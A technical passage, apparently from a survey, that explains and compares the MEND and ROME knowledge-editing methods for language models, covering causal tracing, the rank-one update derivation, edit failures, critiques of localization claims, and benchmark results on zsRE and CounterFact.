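MEND declines much more slowly than Editable Neural Networks as the number of edits grows, though the comparison somewhat favors MEND. To save computation, Mitchell and colleagues allowed Editable Neural Networks one gradient step per edit, while Sinitsin and colleagues had allowed up to ten on CIFAR-10 and typically needed three or four. MEND's decline is still steep for anyone with many corrections to make. At 125 edits, about a third of the test prompts no longer get the new answer, even though the editor trained on batches of that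 size.

As batches grow from 25 to 125 edits, edit success keeps dropping, but the fall in accuracy on unrelated questions levels off at about one percentage point. One likely cause of the drop in edit success is that summed changes partly cancel. According to *EMSEdit* (2025), MALMEN replaces the plain sum with a least-squares problem that combines the separate changes into one.

Making several edits in a row raises a different problem, because MEND trains only on gradients from the unedited model and each edit changes that model's weights. Mitchell and colleagues show two short sequences of edits that worked. In one, they corrected T5-small's answers for the prime minister of India and then the prime minister of the United Kingdom, and both edits held.

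### Edits that reach too far or not far enough

The failure with the Mexican presidency, where T5-small gave the new president's name for the vice president as well, results from how MEND is trained. Mitchell and colleagues computed the locality loss on an input drawn at random and independently of the edit. When the practice edit concerns a head of state, that input is almost never about the person's deputy, so an editor that overwrites answers about closely related subjects incurs almost no penalty during training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their locality examples are too easy.

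Some of MEND's edits overwrote correct answers. T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, named Mahindra as the maker of the Astra, and Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to correct this to Opel. The edited model still named Ford for the Mustang, Tesla for the Model S and Jeep for the Wrangler, but it now named Opel for the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. The questions differed only in the name of the car.

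After another edit, which credited *Thriller* to Michael Jackson, the model also credited him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*. It still answered correctly about Pink Floyd's *Dark Side of the Moon* and Simon and Garfunkel's *Bridge over Troubled Water*, even though those questions were worded more like the edit prompt than the AC/DC question was. Someone checking an edit could not have predicted from the wording which other answers it would change.

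An edit can also fail to carry over to some rewordings of a question. Mitchell and colleagues edited a model to name the firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill as the designer of the Burj Khalifa. The edited model gave the new answer when asked which firm was behind the tower's design, but it still gave the old answer, Jumeirah Group, to the terser "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

To reduce overreach, Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a different locality loss or training on harder unrelated inputs, such as questions about other cars when the edit concerns a car. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, which Meng and colleagues published the following year, test for this damage directly. Harder unrelated inputs would not help with ripple effects, because MEND's loss does not reward the model for drawing conclusions from the new fact. *PropMEND* (2025) calls the structure of the two losses a major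 limitation of MEND and changes that structure.

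## How ROME writes one fact into one layer

ROME is based on a hypothesis about where a transformer recalls facts. Meng and colleagues formed it through causal tracing, which measures how much a single internal state contributes to an answer. ROME needs neither a second network nor practice edits.

### Three runs of the same prompt

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To trace a fact like this, Meng and colleagues ran the model on the prompt three times:

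1. In the clean run, they saved the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise removes much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noisy embeddings but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

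Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. For the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$,

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}_i^{(l)} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o].$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much that probability rises when one state is restored to its clean value. A state with a large indirect effect carries information that the rest of the model can use to produce the correct answer.

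The method works only if the noise is large enough. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the model's token embeddings. When they tried noise no larger than the natural spread of the embeddings, the clean and corrupted runs were so similar that they could hardly measure how much restoring any single state helped.

### The last word of the subject

The main experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. The paper gives this total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

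Restoring the state just before the answer repaired much of the damage, which is unsurprising, since the model reads its prediction from that position. The new finding was a second group of influential states much earlier in the prompt, at the last token of the subject. There the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48, nearly half the total effect. (The paper's appendix says that restoring this state raised the average probability to 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

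A hidden state mixes contributions from attention and from the MLPs, so Meng and colleagues restored the two kinds of output separately. Restoring either kind at a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the average effect of the MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. The MLP peak came from restoring layers 13 to 22, a window centred on layer 17. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, around layer 32.

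Another experiment tested whether the early states had their effect through the MLPs. The team restored a clean state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. The MLPs in the middle layers therefore seem to process the subject's name in a way that later layers need.

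Meng and colleagues proposed from these results that the model retrieves a fact in two stages. First, as the model processes the last token of the subject, the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add information about it to the hidden state. Then attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The researchers also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

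The pattern holds on average but has clear exceptions. When GPT-2 XL named Microsoft as the maker of Windows Media Player, the influential states were at "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, they were at "Mitsubishi". ROME always edits at the last subject token, regardless of where the influential states are for a particular fact.

### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

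The second matrix of an MLP, $W_{proj}$, receives the vector $k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a + h))$ and returns $W_{proj}k$. ROME treats $k$ as a key and $W_{proj}k$ as the value stored under it.

A matrix can store such pairs exactly when the keys are at right angles to each other and have length one. Set

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top.$$

Then $Wk_i = \sum_j v_j (k_j^\top k_i) = v_i$, because every dot product is zero except that of $k_i$ with itself. Real keys overlap, and there are far more of them than the matrix has columns, so the stored values interfere. The best available matrix is the one with the smallest total squared error. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, it minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$ and satisfies

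$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

This way of storing pairs, called a linear associative memory, dates from 1972. Geva and colleagues applied the language of keys and values to transformer MLPs in 2021, and Dai and colleagues later linked individual facts to small sets of "knowledge neurons". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), a critique of this line of research, describes ROME's account as a more intricate version of the same thesis, with one site for recalling a fact and another for copying it to the output. However, ROME uses the whole vector of MLP activations as its key rather than looking for individual neurons.

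### Averaging the key

For the edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow, ROME first needs the key that the chosen layer receives at the last token of "Gazi University". This vector changes somewhat with the words that come before the name, so ROME averages it over $N$ short texts $x_j$ that the model itself has generated at random:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s),$$

where $s$ is the subject's name and $k(\cdot)$ is the key at its last token. The main text of the paper gives 50 texts of two to ten tokens, while the appendix gives 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The exact number matters little. With 60 texts, the overall CounterFact score was 89.2, the same as with 20. With no preceding text at all it was 86.1.

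The key identifies Gazi University but contains nothing about headquarters. A GPT model processes text from left to right, so in a prompt such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", the key at the subject's last token cannot depend on the words that follow. The layer gets nearly the same key whether the prompt is about the university's location, age or founder, so the value ROME stores under that key has to work for all of these prompts.

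### Optimising the value

The next step finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Glasgow". ROME replaces the layer's MLP output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent. With $p$ for the edit prompt and $o^*$ for the new object, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{m:=z}\big[\cdot \mid p'\big]\,\Big\|\,P\big[\cdot \mid p'\big]\Big).$$

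The subscript $m:=z$ marks the model with the substituted output, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term raises the probability of "Glasgow" after each of the random texts, so that the value does not depend on one context. The KL term uses a different prompt, $p'$, of the form "Gazi University is a". It penalises changes in the model's continuation of that prompt, which should normally be "public university" or something similar.

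The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the total loss falls to 0.05, when the new object's average probability is at least about 95%. ROME is known for its closed-form update, but it finds the value with the same kind of optimisation as fine-tuning, applied to one vector instead of a matrix, so no weights have changed yet. A whole edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on a single GPU.

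The KL term is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which editing one property of a subject changes what kind of thing the model takes it to be. It doesn't always succeed. After a ROME edit naming Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J, a larger model, still described it as a game after the same edit. The KL term may fail because it covers only one prompt, while the value affects every sentence that mentions the subject.

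### Deriving the update

ROME now has a key $k_*$ and a value $v_*$ and must change $W$ (short for $W_{proj}$) so that the layer returns one for the other. It also has to disturb the existing pairs as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

To solve it, introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the constraint, and define

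$$L(\hat W, \Lambda) = \tfrac12\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v_*).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

The original matrix satisfies $W K K^\top = V K^\top$. Subtracting this equation removes the stored values, which nobody knows, and leaves

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad C = K K^\top.$$

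Provided that $C$ has an inverse, and because it is symmetric,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

Only $\Lambda$ is still unknown, and the constraint determines it. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $v_* = Wk_* + \Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, so

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The numerator is the residual, which is the value wanted for the key minus the value the layer currently returns. The weight change is an outer product, so it has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

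The derivation assumes that the trained matrix $W$ was already the best least-squares fit to its keys $K$ and values $V$. This holds automatically if $V$ is defined as the layer's outputs before the edit, since then $WK = V$ and the error is zero, even though training never solved the least-squares problem explicitly. Under this definition, ROME makes the smallest possible total change to the layer's existing outputs while storing the new fact, and the formula does not depend on how those outputs are interpreted.

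### What the covariance does

The matrix $C$ shows which directions the layer's keys usually point in. It is an uncentred covariance, computed without subtracting the mean. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles and recording the key at every token, not just at the names of subjects. They could average $kk^\top$ instead of summing it, because multiplying $C$ by a constant does not change the update. $C$ needs to be estimated only once for each layer.

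After the edit, the layer's output for any key $k$ is

$$\hat W k = W k + \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*).$$

For $k = k_*$ the fraction is 1, and the output moves all the way to $v_*$. For any other key, the fraction is how much of the change that key receives. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the fraction would depend on the plain dot product of $k$ and $k_*$, as it does after an ordinary gradient step. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many keys share and more to unusual ones. The edit therefore relies on what distinguishes Gazi University's key from the keys of ordinary text. MEND's editor has to learn from practice edits which directions to avoid, whereas ROME gets this information from $C$.

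Squaring the change and adding it up over all the stored keys gives the total disturbance:

$$\sum_j \|\hat W k_j - W k_j\|^2 = \frac{\|v_* - W k_*\|^2}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Other facts are safest when the residual is small and the subject's key points in a direction that few other keys use.

This guarantee covers only the total change across a sample drawn from all of Wikipedia, so it gives little protection to any particular neighbour. The keys for the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society are a tiny part of that sample. If they lie close to Gazi University's key, they can receive much of the change made to its output while adding almost nothing to the total. Even a small change in one layer's outputs may affect later layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applied ROME to a small transformer trained on an artificial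 network of facts and found that single edits distorted the model's representations of other entities.

### From a successful edit to a claim about storage

Meng and colleagues built ROME partly to test their hypothesis about factual recall, and they took its success as evidence that they knew where and how the model stores facts. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal tracing finds the place where the model recalls a fact.
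- Editing the weights at that place changes the fact.
- Therefore the model stores the fact there.

Tracing gives only limited evidence about which weights store a fact, because it replaces activations and leaves the weights unchanged. A clean state at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added, so its indirect effect shows that useful information has arrived by layer 15 but doesn't identify which layer's weights supplied it. Restoring the MLP outputs comes closer to identifying the layer, but those experiments had to restore ten layers at a time.

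The result of tracing a fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. For the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the trace's peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are a few examples, not a systematic test, but if a fact were stored in one layer, rewording the prompt should not change the layer it traces to.

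Meng and colleagues had good evidence for the premise about editing. They made ROME edits at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, while edits at earlier or later tokens had poor generality, poor locality or both. At the last subject token, both measures peaked in the middle layers. Generality was highest at layer 18, where the paraphrase score was 96.4% and the neighbourhood score fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. The pattern across layers and tokens looked much like the average trace.

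*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, where attention had shown a strong effect, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new answer to the edit prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still called it a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome. Because the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning and the MLP edit used ROME, some of the difference may come from the editing method and not from the location.

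### Testing the link fact by fact

The layers identified by tracing and the layers where editing works best may be similar on average but differ for individual facts. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layer where the model stores that fact, which might be layer 5 for one fact and layer 17 for another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

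They took 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five MLP layers at a time. Many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, including some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Then they used ROME to edit every fact separately at nine different layers, from the first to the last. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an edit achieves:

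$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\theta'}(o^* \mid x_e) - p_\theta(o^* \mid x_e)}{1 - p_\theta(o^* \mid x_e)}.$$

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts that tracing located at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also used regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, and from both together.

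| Score predicted | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite (the edit prompt) | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase (rewordings) | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbourhood (similar subjects) | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, but much of this must be the difference between the last layer and all the others, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Where nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation left for tracing to explain. The paraphrase scores give a better test because they are not so close to the maximum. The choice of layer explains much less of their variation, and adding the tracing effect improves the prediction by only 2.4 percentage points. The evidence therefore still counts against using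 traces to choose a layer for each fact, but the layer explains almost all the variation only for the rewrite score.

The unstable traces in *KnowledgeDebugger* may be another reason for the weak correlations. If a trace depends on the wording of one prompt, it is a noisy measure of where the model recalls the fact, and noise weakens any correlation. This would partly defend the idea that facts have locations, but a single trace would still be an unreliable way to choose a layer.

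The result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with zsRE, with GPT-2 XL, and with a method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. Tracing also added only 0.2 points to the prediction for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. This suggests that the result doesn't arise simply because information about most facts is spread across the whole network.

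They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In some versions the edit erased or strengthened the true fact, where knowing the fact's location ought to help. In another, called fact forcing, the edit had to make the model give the *true* answer even though noise had corrupted the subject, as in a trace. Tracing clearly helped only in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added at most 3.2 points. The experiments covered two models of up to six billion parameters and short English prompts, and Hase and colleagues caution that results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

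### Edits that work in the wrong place

An edit can succeed at a layer where the fact is not stored because all layers add to the same hidden state. A large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so.

This is close to Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture about the middle layers. Both groups note that the conjecture depends on how interchangeable a transformer's layers are, and both cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues, but for opposite claims. Meng and colleagues cite its finding that exchanging layers barely changes a model's behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite the damage that arbitrary swaps cause, which is why they find it puzzling that edits succeed in so many layers.

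*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a more specific explanation. It argues that ROME is roughly equivalent to an intervention that changes an activation along a single direction. Such an intervention can change the model's answer through a direction that normally plays no part in producing it. When the experimenters replaced the whole MLP activation instead, the effect disappeared. If one part of a model passes information to another, every MLP layer between them probably contains such a direction. A successful rank-one edit should then exist in each of those layers, whether or not the layer helps to recall the fact.

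Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argued more generally against inferring location from successful edits. They studied truthfulness instead of single facts, and attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, instead of MLPs. Earlier researchers had used simple classifiers to pick the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same with 16 random heads, the effect was much weaker and often not noticeable, so the original 16 looked special.

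They then replaced the fixed vector with an edit trained to be as effective as possible at the chosen heads. At the original 16 heads, this edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer. It often worked just as well at the random heads. They then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was as effective. None of the five had stood out in the search for truthful heads. The original heads had seemed better largely because the fixed vector was a weak edit, which was also based on the same activations as the search.

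These numbers measure truthfulness, which is a broad habit rather than a single fact like the Space Needle's location, so they aren't direct evidence about ROME. The same reasoning still applies, especially since ROME also finds its value by optimisation. If an edit would have succeeded almost anywhere, its success at layer 18 is no reason to think the fact was stored there. It shows that later layers can use the new information when it enters at that point.

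ROME's own sweep, which compares edits made at different places, is better evidence because some of the edits failed. It supports the narrower conclusion that, on average, ROME edits work better at the last subject token than at other tokens, and better in the middle MLP layers than in the last ones. Hase and colleagues accept the finding about the subject token and credit tracing with suggesting it, although they note that nobody had tested it fact by fact. The sweep does not show that a particular fact is stored in the layer where its trace peaks, or that its trace shows which layer to edit.

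### Choosing a layer in practice

Researchers still use average traces to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) does this with 100 CounterFact prompts for three model families, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. In Qwen3, the average trace's peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction training, so a layer chosen for one version of a model may not suit another.

Average traces also vary with the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest effects at the last subject token in GPT-J, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3, which extends the original finding about tokens to newer models. The layers were less consistent, and in GPT-J the effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule but at layers 13 to 15 for specific instances of the same rule.

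How well an average trace predicts the best layers to edit seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this on two models that write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with causal tracing on both models, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain the mismatch in Dream.

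It is safer to make a sample of edits at several layers and measure the results, as Meng and colleagues did in their sweep. This takes more compute than a trace but directly tests where edits work best. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) also rejects tracing scores as a guide and proposes an alternative that needs less compute and chooses layers using gradients for both the old fact and the new one.

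### One fact, in one direction

Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. Unlike MEMIT, it inserts only one fact at a time.

An edit also works in only one direction, because ROME stores the new value under the subject's key. Editing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which produces a different key and needs a separate edit.

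Even a successful edit can lead the model to invent further details. After ROME made the Garth Knox edit in GPT-J, the model wrote that his parents were from Frankfurt but that he had been born and raised in Hanover. Meng and colleagues warn that such plausible guesses limit a model's use as a source of facts. They also had 15 volunteers compare texts about 50 edited facts. The volunteers more often judged ROME's text consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic measure of fluency had missed.

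Meng and colleagues tested ROME on simple associations between a subject and an object. They did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which may have no single subject token to serve as the key.

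## Comparing a MEND edit with a ROME edit

MEND and ROME arrive at their weight changes by very different routes, but within one linear layer the changes have the same form. Take a single key $k_*$, the input that the layer receives at one token of the edit prompt. Both methods add a column vector times a row vector:

$$\hat W = W + c\,r^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat W k = W k + (r^\top k)\,c.$$

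The edit changes the output for an input $k$ by the column $c$ multiplied by $r^\top k$, so the row $r$ determines how strongly the edit affects each input. Doubling $r$ and halving $c$ gives the same matrix, so we can choose the scale that makes $r^\top k_* = 1$. The output for the edit prompt then changes by exactly $c$, and $r^\top k$ is the fraction of that change that applies to any other input $k$.

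An ordinary fine-tuning step has this form too. Before any rescaling, the ingredients are:

| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning step | The raw key, $k_*$ | The gradient $\delta$ at the layer's output, times $-\alpha$ |
| MEND | The pseudoactivation $\tilde u$ | The pseudodelta $\tilde\delta$, times $-\alpha$ |
| ROME | $C^{-1}k_*$ | The residual, $v_* - Wk_*$ |

MEND learns to produce both the row and column vectors by training on example edits, while ROME computes the row vector with a formula and finds the column vector by optimising the value that the edited layer should output.

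A complete MEND edit adds one such term for every token of the edit example, and in a GPT model it does this in six matrices near the output. A complete ROME edit adds a single term to one matrix.

### A worked example with two-entry keys

Let $W$ be the $2\times2$ identity matrix, so the layer returns every input unchanged. The edit's key is $(1,1)$ and the wanted value is $(3,1)$, so the residual is $(2,0)$. The covariance is $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, which means that keys in ordinary text are larger along the first direction than the second. A neighbouring subject has the key $(1,0)$, and a reworded edit prompt has the key $(0.8,1)$. Every edit below uses the residual as its column, so the edits differ only in their rows.

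The smallest weight change that produces the wanted value, measured by the sum of its squared entries, points its row along the raw key:

$$r = \frac{k_*}{k_*^\top k_*} = (0.5,\,0.5), \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The neighbour gets $0.5 \times 1 = 50\%$ of the change, and its output moves from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$. The rewording gets $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 = 90\%$ of the change.

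ROME first multiplies the key by $C^{-1}$, which gives $(0.25, 1)$, and then divides by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$:

$$r = (0.2,\,0.8), \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the neighbour gets only 20% of the change, so its output moves to $(1.4,0)$. The rewording gets $0.16 + 0.8 = 96\%$. ROME improves on the raw key for both inputs because the neighbour overlaps with the edited subject only in the first direction, which is also the common direction in ordinary text.

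MEND has no formula for the row, which depends on the trained editor. If the editor returned $(0,1)$, for example, the neighbour would get 0% of the change and the rewording 100%, which is ideal. But training isn't guaranteed to find this row. A row of $(1,0)$ would produce the wanted value for the edit prompt just as exactly, while giving the neighbour 100% of the change and the rewording 80%.

The effect on all the stored keys together is $\|c\|^2\, r^\top C\, r$, the sum of the squared changes to their outputs.

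| Row | Neighbour | Rewording | Total disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 0.5)$, the raw key | 50% | 90% | 5.0 |
| $(0.2, 0.8)$, ROME | 20% | 96% | 3.2 |
| $(0, 1)$, a favourable MEND row | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |
| $(1, 0)$, an unfavourable MEND row | 100% | 80% | 16.0 |

ROME has the lowest total, as its derivation implies. The favourable MEND row does better on the neighbour and the rewording, even though it disturbs the stored keys more. This is because ROME protects the average key in ordinary text, while MEND's training losses protect the prompts its designers included in the practice edits. A learned row can beat ROME's formula if those prompts include the kind of neighbour that matters, but it can be much worse if they don't.

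Some neighbours will be changed by the edit whichever row is used. Suppose that another subject has the key $(0.9,1)$, halfway between the edit's key and the rewording's. Its share of the change is then the average of theirs for any row, which is 98% with ROME's row and 100% with the favourable MEND row. A single rank-one change cannot leave an input unchanged if it lies between two inputs that the edit is supposed to affect. MEND can add more terms and edit more layers, which gives it some flexibility that ROME lacks, but the editor still has to learn to use it.

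### What each method needs

MEND needs an editor trained for the particular base model, since the editor works on that model's activations and gradients. It also needs practice edits that resemble the real ones. Meng and colleagues measured how much this matters when they compared ROME with earlier editors on GPT-2 XL. A version of MEND trained to edit continuations of Wikipedia text succeeded on 75.9% of zsRE edit prompts and 65.3% of the rewordings. A second version, trained on 10,000 zsRE records (about 4% of the usual training split), succeeded on 99.4% and 99.3%.

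ROME doesn't need training on example edits, but it needs more information about the fact being edited. To make the model say that Gazi University's headquarters is in Glasgow, the user supplies a template ("The headquarters of {} is in"), the name that fills the gap, and the new object, "Glasgow". The user must supply the name separately because ROME takes its key from the name's last token. MEND needs only the complete prompt and the answer.

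ROME also needs the covariance matrix $C$ for the layer it edits. It computes this once for each model and layer, and Bau Lab, which hosts ROME's project site, offers some precomputed statistics for download. ROME has to repeat its search for the value for every fact, whereas MEND does most of its computation before the first edit. When the base model changes, a MEND user has to retrain the editor, and a ROME user has to recompute $C$ and check that the chosen layer still works.

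MEND finds the column in one step, and the editor must set the step's size from a single gradient. ROME gives more assurance that the edit will work, because it tests its value in the model and keeps adjusting it, usually until the new object is very probable. On the CounterFact edit prompts, the new object's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points after a ROME edit and 70.9 points after an edit by the Wikipedia-trained MEND. Nearly every edit by either method still counted as a success, because the test only checks whether the new object is more probable than the true one. MEND trained on CounterFact reached 99.2 points, so a single step can be enough when the editor has been trained on the right kind of edit.

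### What each method can express

A MEND edit can use any pair of an input and a desired output. Mitchell and colleagues define the output as either a class label or a sequence of tokens, and they allow loss functions other than the usual negative log probability. They could therefore use the same method to relabel a claim as true, correct an answer and change how a passage continues, all without having to identify a subject.

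ROME edits facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. To relabel the claim "Nepal borders France" as true, a user would have to rewrite it as a prompt about Nepal with "France" as the object, which is a somewhat different edit. Instructions, writing styles and facts about several subjects at once are even harder to put in this form.

Even a fact that fits the form can lose its intended meaning when it is edited into a model. One CounterFact edit changes what Frank Jakobsen plays to "pastoral", which refers to a kind of music in the Wikidata entry. ROME searches for a change that makes the word "pastoral" more likely, but it has no way to specify the sense. The edited GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes in Jakobsen's novels, and the edited GPT-J described him grazing livestock in pastoral meadows. MEND did no better, since it barely changed what either model wrote about Jakobsen.

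ROME's dependence on the subject's name also means that an edit may not apply when the name is missing. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong forum post based mostly on tests with GPT-2, uses the Eiffel Tower to show that a ROME edit takes effect only when the subject's tokens appear in the prompt. A question that describes the tower without naming it produces different keys, so the edit has little or no effect.

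The other is that the edit may apply whenever the name appears, whatever the question. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) tested this with edits from WikiData-counterfact, a set of false facts. When asked about a different relation for the edited subject, models edited with ROME or MEMIT often still gave the new object. After the Gazi University edit, for example, a model with this fault might answer "Glasgow" when asked who founded the university. ROME's key does not depend on the relation, so only the value could prevent this.

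MEND may be able to avoid this. At the last token of "Gazi University is headquartered in", the layer's input can reflect both the university and the question about its headquarters, so a suitable row could respond to the combination. But a trained editor may not find such a row. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the edit changes Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine. After a MEND edit, GPT-2 XL gave medicine as Curie's expertise but still described him as collaborating with the physicist Henri Becquerel. It also gave medicine as the area of work of Robert Millikan, another physicist. The MEND edit seems to have responded more to the phrase "area of work" than to the name.

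After the ROME edit, the model generated text in which Curie collaborated with a fellow physician and was famous for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed Millikan in astronomy, as the unedited model wrongly had. But Meng and colleagues preferred MEND's result in another case, an edit that credits *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft. The text from the MEND-edited GPT-2 XL praised the game's graphics and mechanics, while the text from the ROME-edited model confused the game with office software.

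### The 2022 results on zsRE

Meng and colleagues compared the editors on 10,000 zsRE records, making each edit separately to GPT-2 XL and counting only the model's top answers.

| GPT-2 XL on zsRE | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 21.3% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 99.6% | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| MEND, trained on Wikipedia text | 75.9% | 65.3% | 24.1% |
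| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4% | 99.3% | 24.1% |
| ROME | 99.8% | 88.1% | 24.2% |

ROME and the zsRE-trained MEND score almost the same on the edit prompts, but MEND is 11 points ahead on the rewordings. This is roughly what one would expect, since MEND's editor was trained on thousands of zsRE's machine-translated rewordings and ROME uses none. ROME does average over random texts, but this prepares an edit for different contexts, not for a differently worded question.

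Adding noise to ROME's editing procedure makes up part of its shortfall against MEND without practice edits. *See the Unseen* (2024) repeated the test and got almost the same result for ROME, 87.9% on rewordings. With noise, this rose to 92.0%, still about seven points below MEND, while accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 24.3%.

The last column of the table helps little in choosing between the two methods, because even the damage from fine-tuning barely shows up on these random questions.

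### The 2022 results on CounterFact

ROME performed far better than MEND on CounterFact. The test covered 7,500 records, again one edit at a time, and scored each prompt by whether the edited model gave a higher probability to the new object or the true one. The table also includes KnowledgeEditor, the older learned editor.

| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours | Overall |
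|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on Wikipedia text | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% | 52.2 |
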